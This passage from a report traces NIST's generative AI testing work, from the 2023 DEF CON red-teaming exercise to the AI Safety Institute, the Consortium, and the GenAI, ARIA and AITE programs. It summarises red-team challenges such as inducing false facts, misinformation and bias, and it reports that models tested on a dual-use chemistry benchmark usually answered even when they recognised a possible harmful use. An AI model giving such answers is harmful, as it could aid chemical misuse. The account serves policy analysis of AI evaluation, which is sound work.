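The only specific task NIST named was supporting its participation in the AI Village at DEF CON in Las Vegas in August 2023.

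### The DEF CON exercise

The AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists, ran a public red-teaming exercise at the conference with two nonprofits, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence. According to the organizers' press release, Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, 2,244 people attended over two and a half days, including 220 community college students.

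Each participant had 50 minutes at a laptop to try as many of 21 challenges as possible. One was to get a model to make a mathematical mistake, and another to get it to describe a made-up city or mountain range as real. Others covered political misinformation and bias against particular groups. Judges awarded points, and the three highest scorers each won a graphics card worth about $4,500. Eight developers supplied the models, and Scale AI built the testing platform.

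The participants and models exchanged 164,208 messages in 17,469 conversations. (The figure in the press release's headline is slightly too high.)

Humane Intelligence published the findings in 2024, and OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces the summary. The researchers found it hard to tell successful attacks from ordinary use. People talk to chatbots conversationally, so someone who mentions an opinion for context may accidentally lead a model to agree with it. When users were aggressive, the models mostly matched their aggression without escalating it, and in a few cases calmed them down. The researchers thought this was better than what social media algorithms do, but warned that it could still reinforce a user's views.

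The exercise involved a lot of testing but little measurement. Some developers supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied systems with extra layers of protection. The data also don't identify which company's model gave each answer, so nobody can use them to rank the companies. People who attend a hacking conference aren't typical users either. As ITPro Today pointed out in *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses*, the researchers did not claim to determine how common such failures are. Some of them worked for Cohere and Google, whose models were in the exercise, although they described their analysis as independent.

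The White House was more interested in the format. Mislove (2023), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, wrote for its science office that the event had shown that outside red-teaming could work on a large scale. The organizers were still analyzing the data when he wrote this. They held a second exercise in 2024, which simulated a realistic evaluation. *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, called it "less flashy and more procedural."

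### NIST's role at DEF CON

NIST seems to have played a small part in the generative red team exercise at DEF CON. In the notice for a DEF CON talk, *Growing the Community of AI Hackers with the Generative Red Team*, the organizers listed NIST among the observers "coming to learn from hackers". When AI Village announced the exercise, it thanked the White House science office, the National Science Foundation and the Congressional AI Caucus for their support but did not mention NIST.

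According to Mislove, NIST had some indirect influence because the organizers drew on the AI RMF when choosing which risks to cover. It also planned to publish a paper in October 2023 with Humane Intelligence and the Wilson Center, a think tank, on how the exercise put the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights into practice. It is unclear whether that paper came out.

None of these accounts mentions the working group. Volunteers had until 9 July to sign up, about a month before the conference, so they had little time to contribute. Some may have advised NIST or taken part as hackers, but there is no record of it.

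### The AI Safety Institute and its Consortium

In November 2023, Vice President Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute, a new body within NIST. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, described its plans in slides published with Tabassi's in June 2024. The institute would test the most advanced models directly, starting with capabilities that could threaten national security, and share its findings with the developers. An open volunteer group would have struggled to do this, since companies are unlikely to give thousands of outsiders access to unreleased models.

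The institute also involved outsiders through the AI Safety Institute Consortium, which Raimondo announced in February 2024 with more than 200 members, according to NIST (2024). By June it had more than 280 members and five working groups, on generative AI risk management, synthetic content, capability evaluations, red-teaming, and safety and security. The Consortium's generative AI group was separate from the one Raimondo had launched in 2023.

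Joining the Consortium is also harder than joining the working group, which only required volunteers to fill in a form. Consortium members must sign a research agreement with NIST, and according to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, individuals cannot join on their own behalf. NIST also screens applicants and tells members exactly how they may describe the Consortium in public.

Both bodies have since changed their names. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (NIST, 2025). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a change that came after Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to use the term "Super Intelligence" (Morales, 2026).

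The center still tests for national security risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. Its duties now also include assessing models from rival countries and opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. In 2026 it evaluated models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai.

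A recent project shows how this testing differs from the DEF CON exercise. In October 2026, Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 questions, developed with the center, about chemistry knowledge that people could use for good or harm. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale tested about 30 leading models on the questions. The models typically got about half right, and the best got about 67%. They usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use.

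Experts wrote and reviewed the questions, and Scale kept them private because models can learn the answers to public tests. This makes the scores more reliable, but outsiders can't check the questions.

In May 2026, NIST changed the Consortium's name to the NIST AI Consortium and gave it a broader role in AI innovation and adoption. According to NIST, the Consortium now has six task groups, including one that will write templates for documenting AI systems and a revived one on chemical and biological security. NIST expected the Consortium's activities to "resume in earnest" that August, which suggests they had slowed or stopped.

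### GenAI, ARIA and AITE

NIST also started its own evaluation programs. It launched the first, NIST GenAI, in April 2024 as a series of public challenges. The pilot focused on how human-made content differs from AI-made content, according to a NIST bulletin (2024). One aim of the program is to help people tell the two apart. NIST published the results of the pilot's text evaluation in June 2025. According to the program's website, NIST scheduled two challenges for October 2026, another on text and one on adding and detecting image watermarks.

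The second program, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), followed in May 2024. Its team included Rumman Chowdhury, a co-founder of Humane Intelligence who had led the design of the DEF CON challenges. That August, Humane Intelligence and NIST recruited members of the public for a contest to find flaws in AI office software, as reported in Axios' *Government-backed program recruiting a team to stress-test AI* (2024). DEF CON is clearly connected to NIST's later testing through Chowdhury and her organization.

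In July 2026, NIST launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a platform that tests models on data their developers have never seen. Outside organizations can submit a model or a dataset with a task. The first three tasks involve analyzing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to NIST (2026). AITE is much closer to measurement than the DEF CON exercise was, because every model faces the same data and scoring, and NIST plans to publish the uncertainty of each score.

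AITE is still very small. It started with results from a single model, although NIST hopes to eventually offer hundreds of tests, according to the program's road map (NIST, 2026). NIST is also working on guidance for organizations that want to design their own evaluations, and it released a draft of a four-stage method in August 2026, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

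### Whether the working group contributed

These programs cover much of what NIST described in the midterm goal, but that does not mean the working group helped with them. The documents that describe them give no evidence that it did:

| Program | Began | Evidence of a contribution by the working group |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | None. Tabassi put both on one timeline without connecting them |
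| Consortium | February 2024 | None. NIST linked its work to Executive Order 14110 |
| NIST GenAI | April 2024 | None. NIST launched it in response to the same order |
| ARIA | May 2024 | None. Tabassi named the team but did not mention the group |
| AITE | July 2026 | None. NIST credited its own testing division |

Some volunteers probably worked for organizations that later joined the Consortium, and they may have taken ideas with them. But the group's clearest contribution to testing is the advice on how to test in the Generative AI Profile, which NIST produced under the short-term goal. Pre-deployment testing was one of the Profile's four topics.

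The Consortium may have made the working group less useful to NIST. The Consortium also covered risk management and red-teaming, and its members had formally agreed to contribute expertise, data or models. If NIST did shift its attention to the Consortium, people not backed by an organization lost a way to take part.

### Beneficial uses

The group's long-term goal was to explore how generative AI could help with major problems in health, the environment and climate change. This involves starting with a problem and asking whether AI would help more than the alternatives, whereas risk managers usually start with a system that someone already has or wants and ask what could go wrong.

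A county might consider using a language model to translate flood warnings. To manage the risk, it would check the translations for errors and decide who must approve each message. To explore the opportunity, it would find out which residents can't read the current warnings. It would then compare the model with human translators and with messages translated in advance, because the model could pass every safety check and still not be worth using.

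The working group could have collected cases like this, identified what was holding organizations back, or proposed ways to measure whether an AI tool had helped. Volunteers from hospitals or environmental agencies would have been well placed to do so, but NIST did not specify any such project. In its announcement, it followed the goal with a sentence about its usual subject, managing risks "before, during and after" the development and use of AI applications.

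Tabassi's June 2024 list of NIST's main AI achievements includes the group's launch and the draft profile but nothing on beneficial uses. NIST's announcement of the group, last updated in April 2026, does not mention any results either. Members may still have discussed beneficial uses in their online workspace, which neither page would necessarily record.

NIST may have dropped the goal. Executive Order 14110 gave the agency about a dozen tasks with deadlines up to January 2025, on subjects such as red-teaming, privacy and synthetic content. None was about finding beneficial uses. NIST's budget was also shrinking, so it had good reason to set aside a goal with no deadline.

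The other explanation is that the goal was always an aspiration outside NIST's main job. NIST's mission is to promote innovation and competitiveness by advancing "measurement science, standards, and technology". It can help a hospital measure whether an AI tool works, but it doesn't run hospitals or decide which diseases deserve the most attention. This explanation seems more likely, because NIST never attached a product or a method to the goal. But both could be true, since a vague aspiration is easy to drop when more urgent work arrives.

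NIST has since taken on more work that applies AI, separately from the working group. In August 2026 it joined the Genesis Mission (NIST, 2026), a national effort President Trump established to speed up scientific discovery with AI (ExecutiveGov, *Trump Signs EO Establishing Genesis Mission to Bolster AI Use*). NIST's part involves two centers it announced in December 2025, one for manufacturing and one for protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government, operates both (MITRE, 2025).
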